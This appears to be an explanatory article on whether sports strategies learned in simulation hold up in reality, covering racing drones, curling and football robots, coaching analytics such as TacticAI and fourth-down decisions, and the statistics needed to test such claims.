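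In the missing test, which would be simple to run, the robot would play the same people with the learned strategy and with the "aim for the middle" rule, switching between them in random order without telling the players which was in use. If the learned strategy won 63% of points and the simple rule 53%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 380 points, or roughly 22 games, with each. It would take more if the strategy's advantage varied from person to person.

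## Drone racing, curling and other robot sports: what real data added

Ace's simulator relied heavily on recordings of human shots. Robots in other sports have needed different real data, depending on what their simulators got wrong. For racing drones, the main problem was errors in the onboard sensors.

### Swift's fifty seconds of flight

In first-person-view drone racing, pilots wear headsets showing the view from their drone's camera and steer the drone through a series of gates at speeds that can exceed 100 kilometres per hour. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that races using only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer.

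Swift's policy takes in an estimate of the drone's position and movement, the location of the next gate and its own last command. It sets the total thrust and how fast the drone should rotate. In training, it was rewarded for approaching the next gate, keeping that gate in view and flying smoothly, and it lost 5 for a crash. This surrogate objective did not depend on an opponent.

The first stage of training took 50 minutes on one computer. The team then used real flights to correct the simulator:

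1. The simulator-trained policy flew the real track three times, about 50 seconds in all, while external motion-capture cameras supplied the drone's exact position.
2. The researchers compared the drone's own estimates of its position and movement with the motion-capture data, and its real accelerations with the simulated ones.
3. They added both kinds of error to the simulator. The sensing errors varied from flight to flight, so a statistical model generated many plausible versions of them. The acceleration errors were mostly repeatable, so the simulator looked up the five most similar recorded moments and used their average error.
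4. The policy trained further in the corrected simulator, then flew with onboard sensors only.

In drone racing, a second round of corrections changed the simulated lap time by only 0.02 seconds. The gates don't move, whereas the first table-tennis robot needed repeated rounds because people changed their shots as it improved.

Swift used more real data than the 50 seconds. The team had already fitted its model of air resistance and lift to recorded flights on the same track, and used logs from the real drone to model the drone's battery and motor controller.

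To test whether the corrections helped, the team compared Swift with three alternatives: a policy trained with idealised physics and perfect position data, the same kind of policy trained with domain randomisation, and a controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. All of them finished the track under idealised conditions. When the test included realistic sensor errors, realistic aerodynamics or both, Swift succeeded every time, but none of the alternatives completed a lap.

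But these tests all ran in simulation, and the sensor errors came from the same model that Swift had trained with. The alternatives got further round the track when the team gave them that model too, although only Swift finished reliably. The alternatives also assumed idealised physics, whereas Swift's simulator already included aerodynamics fitted to real flights. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate what the 50 seconds of real data added. In the flights that collected that data, the uncorrected policy could fly the real track when motion capture supplied its position, so sensing errors were probably a bigger obstacle than errors in the simulated physics.

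Three human champions practised on the track for a week and then competed against Swift in three-lap races. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Overall, it won 15 of 25 races, or 60%, with a Wilson interval of 41% to 77%. Swift could clearly beat champions, but these results don't show whether it would beat them more often than not.

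Swift's fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human one. Of its ten losses, two came from being slower, four from hitting a gate and four from colliding with the opponent. The simulator could not predict the collisions with opponents because it didn't include any. Swift also flew for the fastest expected time whatever the state of the race, while a human pilot with a clear lead could slow down and avoid risks.

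### Abu Dhabi, 2025 and 2026

Swift's developers could use motion capture to collect data on the track where it raced. The rules of a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned external tracking and precise measurement of the course, and teams flew a drone designed by the organisers with a single camera. MonoRace, from Delft University of Technology, won. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, calls it the first AI-controlled drone to beat a human pilot in an international racing competition, though the article misdates the race to November.

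Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, relied on domain randomisation, varying most of the drone's physical parameters by 40–50% during training. The policy had no further training on real flights, but the system used real measurements in other ways:

- Data from fast flights showed which aerodynamic effects the simulator needed. The team also threw the drone, without propellers, so that it spun in free fall, and used its motion sensors to measure how its mass was distributed.
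- The network that finds gates in the camera image learned from 3,500 artificial images and 500 real ones.
- The camera had a flexible mount, so its angle changed after crashes and repairs. A program re-estimated the angle from images recorded in flight.

The team trained six policies for the competition, with two-lap times ranging from about 16 to 23 seconds. It ran each one 100 times in simulation with the physics varied by 30%, and all six succeeded in roughly 90% of those flights. Real completion times closely matched the simulated averages, but crash rates matched less well. On the real track, the 17-second policy crashed in two of its first seven flights, both times because hard turns and vibration had pushed the accelerometer past its limit. Seven flights are too few to rule out a true success rate of 90%, but the simulator did not model the cause of the crashes, because it always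 gave the policy its exact position.

MonoRace met a human world champion in each of three knockout rounds. It finished the first in 17.18 seconds and the second in 16.59, and did not finish the final. Both times were much faster than the fastest human time in the event, 19.14 seconds. But no human opponent finished any of the three races, so they are weak evidence of how often MonoRace would win.

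The human pilot won this time. In the next season's best-of-nine final, held in January 2026, Minchan Kim of South Korea beat an autonomous drone from the team TII Racing (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). According to DroneDJ (2026), the score was four wins each when the drone clipped a gate in the last race and failed to recover. Bernama reports TII Racing's fastest lap as 12.032 seconds, the best by any autonomous drone at the championship.

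Swift couldn't recover from crashes either, because each simulated flight ended at the first crash and the policy never practised what to do next. Human pilots can hit something at full speed and keep flying if the drone still works, an ability that simulated lap times don't measure.

### Curling on changing ice

In curling, two teams take turns sliding heavy stones across ice towards a target. The ice changes during a match, and the rules leave no time to retrain a policy between throws. *An adaptive deep reinforcement learning framework enables curling* (Won, Müller and Lee, 2020) presents Curly, a pair of robots in which one aims and the other throws. The team added "temporal features" to ordinary reinforcement learning to help the policy compensate for changing conditions. UPI (2020) explains that Curly uses the result of each throw to correct later ones.

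Much of Curly's real data arrived during the match. According to a summary of the research on Microsoft's website, adapting during play was crucial and compared very favourably with simply transferring a simulator-trained model. Swift's team, by contrast, could collect the errors once, before the races, and reuse them.

Curly won three of four official matches against expert South Korean teams, including top-ranked women's teams and the reserve squad of the national wheelchair team. The Wilson interval for its win rate is 30% to 95%. The journalist Gary Stix reports that no brooms were used. Players normally sweep the ice in front of a moving stone to change how far it travels and how much it curves, so if the women's teams played without brooms, they gave up an important skill. Wheelchair teams don't sweep. The matches are good evidence that Curly could throw accurately on real ice, but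 weaker evidence that it could beat the women's teams at their usual game.

### Two-legged football, measured movement by movement

In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained a 51-centimetre-tall humanoid robot to play one-against-one football. It first learned to get up and to score, then trained against earlier versions of itself. The researchers measured how a real motor responded under a known load and fitted the simulated motors to match. They used no real data in the training itself.

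During training, the simulator randomly varied the floor friction, sensor delays and the robot's weight, and gave the robot random pushes. Policies trained this way performed much the same on the real robot as in simulation, while those trained without these variations fell over every step or two on the real robot and couldn't score.

| Measure | Learned policy, simulation | Learned policy, real robot | Scripted movements, real robot |
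|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.51 m/s | 0.57 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| Turning speed | 3.19 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s | 0.71 rad/s |
| Time to get up | 0.73 s | 0.93 s | 2.52 s |
| Ball speed, kick from standing | 2.12 m/s | 2.02 m/s | 2.07 m/s |
| Goals when it had to get up and score within 10 seconds | 70% | 58% | – |

The differences between simulation and reality range from 5% for kicking to 28% for getting up. They are much smaller than the learned policy's advantage over the scripted movements in walking, turning and getting up, so simulation alone would have led to the right choice for those skills. The learned and scripted kicks are too close to tell which is better.

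The scoring rates come from 50 attempts in simulation and 50 in the real world, so the 12-percentage-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 19 points and may be partly due to chance. The real robot got up and kicked the ball every time, so any extra failures came from where the ball went.

These results are limited because the robot got the positions of the ball and the other player from fourteen motion-capture cameras, which removed most of the sensing problem that drones face. The simulation also idealised the motors, and the real robot's behaviour was so sensitive to battery charge that it could run for only 5 to 10 minutes at a time.

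There is less evidence about opponents. In one test on the real robot, a second robot stood still between it and the ball. The first robot walked around the second in all ten trials and scored in nine. The paper's win rates against moving opponents come from simulated matches.

### A football tactic that nobody compared on the field

A larger humanoid, ARTEMIS, won the adult-size competition at RoboCup 2024, an international tournament for autonomous robots, scoring 45 goals in six matches. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe its hardware and software in *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer*. Its tactics are chosen by hand-written rules, not a learned policy, but its win shows how a real victory can seem to confirm a claim tested only in simulation.

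The team built a simple match simulator that tracked the position and velocity of the ball and each player. They used it to test two ways of choosing where to kick against a default of always shooting at the goal. Both gave better average results than the default. The most common outcome when kicking away from opponents was a loss, while kicking to the spot closest to the goal often won 4–3.

The paper doesn't compare these tactics in real matches. The 45 goals show that the complete robot was very good, but many of them may be due to its kick. ARTEMIS kicks without breaking stride, its foot reaches 3.2 metres per second, and 42 of 50 test shots at goal went in. A robot that shoots this well might have won with any of the three tactics. The match simulator also used a simple model of the ball, so an advantage for passing in simulation could disappear in real matches if passes went astray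 more often.

The team already plays practice matches between two ARTEMIS robots. It could test the claim directly by giving the robots different tactics and swapping the tactics after each match, though detecting a small advantage would take many matches.

### A rally with Zheng Jie

A public demonstration can be even harder to interpret than a tournament win. Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) covers an event in Beijing on 22 August 2026, presented as the first singles tennis match between a person and a humanoid robot. Galbot's robot exchanged forehands and backhands with Zheng, a former champion, and served at over 100 kilometres per hour. It fell while chasing a high ball, but got up within seconds and kept playing.

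The article gives no score, rules or winner. Zheng "raised the difficulty" with a high ball and later moved the robot deliberately from side to side, which sounds more like exploring what it could do than trying to end each point quickly, as she would in a competitive match. The event is evidence that a humanoid can rally with an expert who controls the difficulty, but it doesn't show whether the robot could win a set. The article also doesn't explain how the robot was trained, so it can't show how well simulated tennis transfers to a real court.

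*Imitation-relaxation reinforcement learning for sparse badminton strikes via dynamic trajectory generation* reports that a simulator-trained robot arm hit 90% of shuttlecocks, achieved 70% landing accuracy and kept up rallies of more than six strokes with a person. These figures are better evidence of the arm's control than a news report, but they don't show whether it could beat a person, because neither side had to win the point. A competitive test of Galbot's robot would need stated rules, an opponent with a reason to win and the score of every match, as Sony published for Ace.

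### Speed, surfaces and contact

Simulation predicted results best for MonoRace flying alone, where the course was fixed, the team had measured the drone's physics, and performance was judged by time. Its next-best predictions were for the football robot's separate movements.

| Case | Contact with an opponent | Changing conditions | How well simulation predicted reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoRace alone | None | Sensor errors, shifting camera angle | Lap times well, crashes less well |
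| Swift in races | Collisions in the air | Sensor errors | No opponent in the simulator |
| Curly | Only through the stones | Ice | Poorly without adaptation during play |
| Football robot, single skills | None, or an opponent standing still | Battery charge, loosening joints | Within 5–28% for movements |
| ARTEMIS's tactics | Frequent | Crowding, blocked view of the ball | Not tested |

MonoRace reached about 100 kilometres per hour, yet its lap times weren't hard to predict. The high speed did cause sensor problems by blurring images and overloading the accelerometer. Curling is much slower, but the ice changed in ways the simulator couldn't predict. These systems differ in too many ways for the table to separate the effect of each difference.

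MonoRace won the solo time trial but finished third in a race among four autonomous drones at the same event, after flying into another drone. It had taken off first and was more than twice as fast as the slowest drones, so it had to lap them, but it had no means of detecting other drones.

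## Testing simulated tactics as advice to human athletes

Researchers can also give a strategy developed in simulation to athletes as advice, instead of having a robot carry it out. To test the advice, they have to find out whether players who follow it do better than they would have without it.

Four kinds of test bear on this claim. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What happens | What it can show |
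|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | Coaches or players rate the suggestions | The tactic looks sensible |
| Match records | Analysts reweight past results | How the tactic did when players already used it |
| Natural experiment | Some teams take up the tactic and others don't | Its effect in real matches, if the teams are otherwise alike |
| Controlled trial | Researchers decide at random who uses it | Its effect for those players against those opponents |

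### Expert judgement

*TacticAI* (Wang, Veličković and colleagues, 2023) presents a Google DeepMind system that suggests changes to corner kicks in football. The system was trained on 7,176 Premier League corners, using the position, velocity, height and weight of each of the 22 players. One part predicts who will touch the ball first, and the right player is among its top three predictions 78% of the time. Another part learned to reproduce real set-ups given whether a shot followed. To get a suggestion, a coach enters a real corner with that outcome reversed, and the system proposes new positions and movements for one team.

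Three data scientists, a video analyst and a coaching assistant at Liverpool FC compared 50 suggestions with the original set-ups and marked each suggestion as better (+1), worse (−1) or no different (0). The average mark was 0.7, and a majority of raters favoured the suggestion in 45 of the 50 cases. In a separate task, the raters were not much better than chance at telling generated set-ups from real ones.

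This is good evidence that the suggestions make sense to people who know the game. But the system learned by reproducing real corners, so its output should look realistic whether or not it would prevent goals. The raters also judged static set-ups in which only one team had changed. In a match, attackers who see a defender in a new place can run somewhere else. A good routine may also improve the chance of a goal by only a percentage point or two, which nobody can see in a diagram.

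Lin, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *VirtualFencer*, tested a simulated sabre fencer in a similar way. They extracted about 1.5 hours of movement from videos of 40 international bouts and sorted it into 30 kinds of action. The program picks its next action based on how often real fencers chose each one after the same two previous actions, adjusted for the distance between the fencers and for which of them has priority, the right to score if both hit. It therefore learned what fencers tend to do and was not rewarded for winning.

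In two studies, current and former fencers from the top level of American college sport ranked three options by how well they followed good strategy. In one, 23 fencers ranked options for the next action in a real touch. In the other, 20 ranked whole touches that the program had fenced against itself.

| Share of first places | Real fencers | VirtualFencer | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action (575 rankings) | 52% | 27% | 21% |
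| Whole touch (500 rankings) | 35% | 44% | 21% |

The program's single choices did only a little better than random ones, yet its whole touches came first more often than touches from elite competition. Some participants found the jerky animations hard to follow, which may explain part of this. Either way, the test is a poor measure of what wins, because touches from real international fencing came first only a third of the time.

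Four fencers with more than ten years' experience also played five touches each against the program, and rated its grasp of strategy between under-14 and junior (under-20) level. They played by choosing from a menu of 30 actions, without having to perform a lunge or react in time. Their ratings describe how the program plays, but these studies didn't test whether a fencer would improve by practising with it.

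### Match records

Records of real matches contain results, so they can test more than plausibility. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well one policy would do from data that another policy produced. Its simplest form, importance sampling, counts each recorded result more heavily if the new policy would choose that action more often than the player did:

V̂(π) = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

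Here n is the number of recorded decisions, xᵢ is the situation, aᵢ is the action the player took and rᵢ is the result. The player chose that action with probability μ, and the new policy would choose it with probability π.

Suppose a tennis player has hit 1,000 serves, 900 wide and 100 down the middle, and won 60% of the points after wide serves and 70% after middle ones. That is 610 points, or 61%. A simulator recommends serving each way half the time. The weight is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for each wide serve and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for each middle serve, so the estimate is

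(540 × 0.56 + 70 × 5) / 1,000 = 65%

The advice seems to be worth four percentage points, but the estimate depends heavily on a hundred middle serves and gets worse as such serves become rarer.

| Middle serves in the 1,000 | Weight on each | Margin of error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | ±3 points |
| 100 | 5 | ±8 points |
| 10 | 50 | ±26 points |
| 0 | – | No estimate |

With ten middle serves, one lucky point moves the estimate by five percentage points. More refined formulas reduce the error, but they can't provide results for serves that nobody hit. *The Counterfactual Combine* (2026), which evaluates American football kickers and baseball batters from match records, therefore relies on the common assumption that the probability of each choice never gets too close to zero.

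The problem is worse for sequences of decisions because the weights multiply. Mohan's simulated tennis agent lobbed about 60% of the time in rallies, while professionals do so about 10% of the time. Each lob in the records would have a weight of 6, and a run of five would have a weight of 6⁵ = 7,776. If professionals chose each shot independently, they would lob five times in a row in only about one of every 100,000 five-shot sequences. The records therefore provide less evidence about a simulated tactic the more it differs from what professionals do.

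Even with plenty of data, the estimate assumes that opponents won't change. In the example, receivers expect a wide serve and cover it. These invented figures show the server's chance of winning the point if the receivers adjust.

| | Receiver covers wide | Receiver covers the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Serve wide | 60% | 75% |
| Serve to the middle | 70% | 50% |

The records contain only the left-hand column. On those figures, serving to the middle every time looks best, winning 70% of points, but receivers would soon cover the middle and cut this to 50%. When receivers switch against the half-and-half plan, its win rate falls only from 65% to 62.5%, so the player gains 1.5 percentage points instead of the predicted four.

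Analysts often avoid extreme weights by fitting a model that predicts the result of any action, including those nobody took. But they may then use the same model, with the same errors, both to choose the tactic and to evaluate it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) found that this kind of evaluation showed gains of about 60% even when the true gain was zero. All but two of the 55 management papers it examined had used this method, and the literature had reported improvements of 22–75%.

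TacticAI's numerical results have the same weakness. Its shot predictor estimated that the attacking suggestions raised the chance of a shot from 18% to 31%, and that the defensive ones lowered it from 75% to 69%. The predictor and the network that makes the suggestions are separate, but both learned from the same corner kicks, so they may share mistakes.

*Should They Shoot?* (2026) estimates whether a footballer in a given position would do better to shoot, and treats the player's actual choice as a weak hint about the right answer. This makes the estimates more stable in situations where players seldom shoot and data are scarce. It also pulls the advice in those situations towards what players already do, so the method is less likely to show that they are wrong.

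### Fourth downs in American football

American football has the longest record of teams acting on a model's advice. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. On the fourth, it can kick for a field goal, worth three points, or punt the ball far from its own end. It can also "go for it" by trying to gain the remaining yards, keeping the ball if it succeeds and handing it over on the spot if it fails.

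David Romer's *It's Fourth Down and What Does the Bellman Equation Say?* used NFL games from 1998 to 2000 to estimate the value of having the ball at each point on the field, and concluded that coaches kicked far too often. Later analysts estimated the chance of winning from each situation and recommended whichever choice made winning most likely.

Coaches choose whether to go for it on fourth down, so their decisions don't provide a true natural experiment. Researchers have tried to imitate one by pairing similar plays. In *What was lost?*, Yam and Lopez (2019) took plays from 2004–2016 on which a popular model recommended going for it. They dropped more than 900 plays with no comparable match, then paired each remaining kick with an attempt by another team that had the same distance to go and a similar chance of winning at a similar stage of the game. Across 7,698 pairs, going for it was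 better by 1.9 percentage points of win probability, which adds up to about 0.4 extra wins per team over a 16-game season.

Matching can only account for what the records contain. Official records round the distance to whole yards, so "fourth and one" covers anything from a few inches to almost two yards. Chips in the ball and the players' shoulder pads later gave exact distances, which Lopez (2019) used to check the earlier work in *Bigger data, better questions, and a return to fourth down behavior*. On fourth and one, teams that went for it typically had 0.70 yards to go, while teams that kicked had 0.98, so coaches had been using information that the analysts lacked. Attempts succeeded about 79% of the time from a few inches but 55% from the long end of the range. The aggressive strategy was worth 0.35 wins a year in 2017–2019 when calculated with rounded distances, but 0.22 with exact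 ones.

Selection can also bias the figures the other way. Weaker teams are more often behind late in a game and so make more desperate attempts, which lowers the average success rate. *Fourth Down Conversion Frequencies Are Higher Than You Think* (Brill and Wyner, 2024) found that 42.7% of attempts with five yards to go succeeded, but that evenly matched teams should expect 43.7%. This correction is much smaller than the one for exact distance.

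The win-probability estimates behind the advice are also less certain than they appear. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023), in *Analytics, have some humility*, note that 229,635 first-down plays come from only 4,101 games with a winner, and all plays in a game share the same result. They resampled the games 101 times, refitted the model each time and counted how often the recommendation stayed the same. For one play in 2023, going for it was a strong choice under a well-known public model, adding 3.6 percentage points of win probability. Their estimate was 1.1 points, with a 90% interval from −4 to +5, and the field goal was the better choice in 44% of the refitted models.

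The researchers were confident in the recommendation on 48% of fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, meaning that at least 83% of the refitted models agreed. They considered it uncertain on 27%. These figures are too optimistic, because resampling can't reveal errors that every version of the model shares.

The criticism doesn't overturn the main finding. On plays where Brill and colleagues were confident of the best choice, coaches chose correctly 91% of the time when they should have kicked but only 49% when they should have gone for it. Their model also used rounded distances, so some of the coaches who kicked when it favoured going for it may have been right. The evidence supports going for it more often in clear cases but gives little reason to criticise a coach for a close decision.

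NFL teams have since taken the advice to go for it more often on fourth down. According to Fox Sports' *Why NFL Offenses Are Going For It on Fourth Down* (2025), they went for it 451 times in 2014 and succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 766 times and 57% in 2024. Even on fourth and one, the success rate rose from 65% to 71% while the share of teams going for it rose from 42% to 71%. This is encouraging, because the success rate should have fallen if defences had learned to stop these plays. But offences also had new quarterbacks and new plays by then, which may have raised it. League-wide figures also can't show extra wins, since every win for one team is a loss for another. Yam and Lopez had warned that the benefit to each team would shrink if several adopted the strategy.

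Some advice may be impossible to confirm from results. A football team that is 14 points behind and scores a touchdown, worth six, can kick for one more point or try a harder play for two. Analysts recommend trying for two. They assume that the team will score another touchdown, its opponent won't score again, and it will never miss a kick, succeed on half of its two-point tries, and win half of its overtimes. Trying for two then gives a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 62.5% chance of winning, compared with 50% for kicking both times.

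Recht (2026), in *Go for Two to Know Exactly What You Need*, compared trying for two with kicking in games from the start of the 2025 season to early November 2026. Teams that tried for two won 2 games and lost 11, and teams that kicked won 2, lost 8 and tied 1. Recht says these samples are far too small to show which choice is better. Trailing teams mostly lose either way, so the advantage would be small in practice. If trying for two raised the chance of winning from 15% to 19%, showing this reliably would take about 1,400 games with each choice, or more than a century at the current rate.

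### Controlled trials

A trial that randomly assigned athletes to use a tactic would avoid the problem of hidden differences. No published trial appears to have done this with a tactic learned in simulation, comparing those athletes with others who played as usual. This is the largest gap in the evidence for coaching claims. Yam and Lopez call such an experiment infeasible in the National Football League, where no coach would choose plays at random.

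A randomised test would be easier where less is at stake, or where two options look equally good to the coach. For corner kicks, a team could practise its usual routine and a suggested one, then draw lots before each corner to choose between them. A team takes about five corners per match. If the suggestion raised the chance of a shot from 18% to 31%, as TacticAI's predictor estimated, about 170 corners with each routine would be enough to detect the rise, which would take one team less than two league seasons. If the true rise were three percentage points, the test would need about 2,700 corners with each routine, which would take a whole 20-team league about a season and a half.

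The analysis should count every corner under the routine the draw selected, even if the players carried it out badly. A tactic that athletes can't perform is poor advice, and leaving out the failed attempts would hide this. The trial should also report early and late matches separately because opponents study recordings.

Testing a simulator as a training partner would need a different design. Researchers would assign players, not single plays, to train with either the program or a coach for the same number of hours over several weeks, then have both groups face the same opponents. If the second group had no coaching, any difference in results could come from the first group's extra practice.

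### What Go players learned from programs

The best evidence that people can learn from a strategy developed by a machine comes from board games. Białecki, Mastalerz and Zhou (2026), in *Play Like Champions*, cite analyses showing that elite chess players have improved steadily since strong programs became available, with similar patterns in Go. The Go evidence is more striking because the change came suddenly, after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to grade more than 5.8 million moves made by Go professionals between 1950 and 2021. Professionals made significantly better moves after such programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these became more closely linked with good decisions.

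This is a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so other changes in training could have contributed. The grades also come from the same kind of program the players were studying, so they can't be used to detect mistakes that the program and the players share. But programs like these beat professionals easily, so for ordinary positions their judgement is the best measure available, and the improvement is much more convincing than a panel's opinion of a diagram.

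The transfer was easier than it would be in tennis because Go has no sim-to-real gap and anyone can place a stone where a program would, whereas a tennis tactic may require a serve that the player can't hit. Go players could also load their own games into a program, find their worst move, and try out replies until they understood why it was bad. This taught them how to answer an opponent who adjusts, which they couldn't learn from a fixed recommendation such as "serve to the middle half the time".

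Exact rules aren't enough by themselves. StarCraft II is its own simulator, and AlphaStar reached the top 0.2% of players in 2019, but Białecki and colleagues know of no comparable case of its skill helping people improve. A StarCraft player has to carry out a plan at speed while managing an army and an economy. Białecki and colleagues trained their own system on 23,305 professional games. It compares a losing player's economic statistics with those of winners and lists what to change. They call the results "model-generated hypotheses". Some of the statistics describe the economy at the end of the game, when the loser may have little left, so advice to finish with a larger economy may describe a result of winning rather than a way to win.
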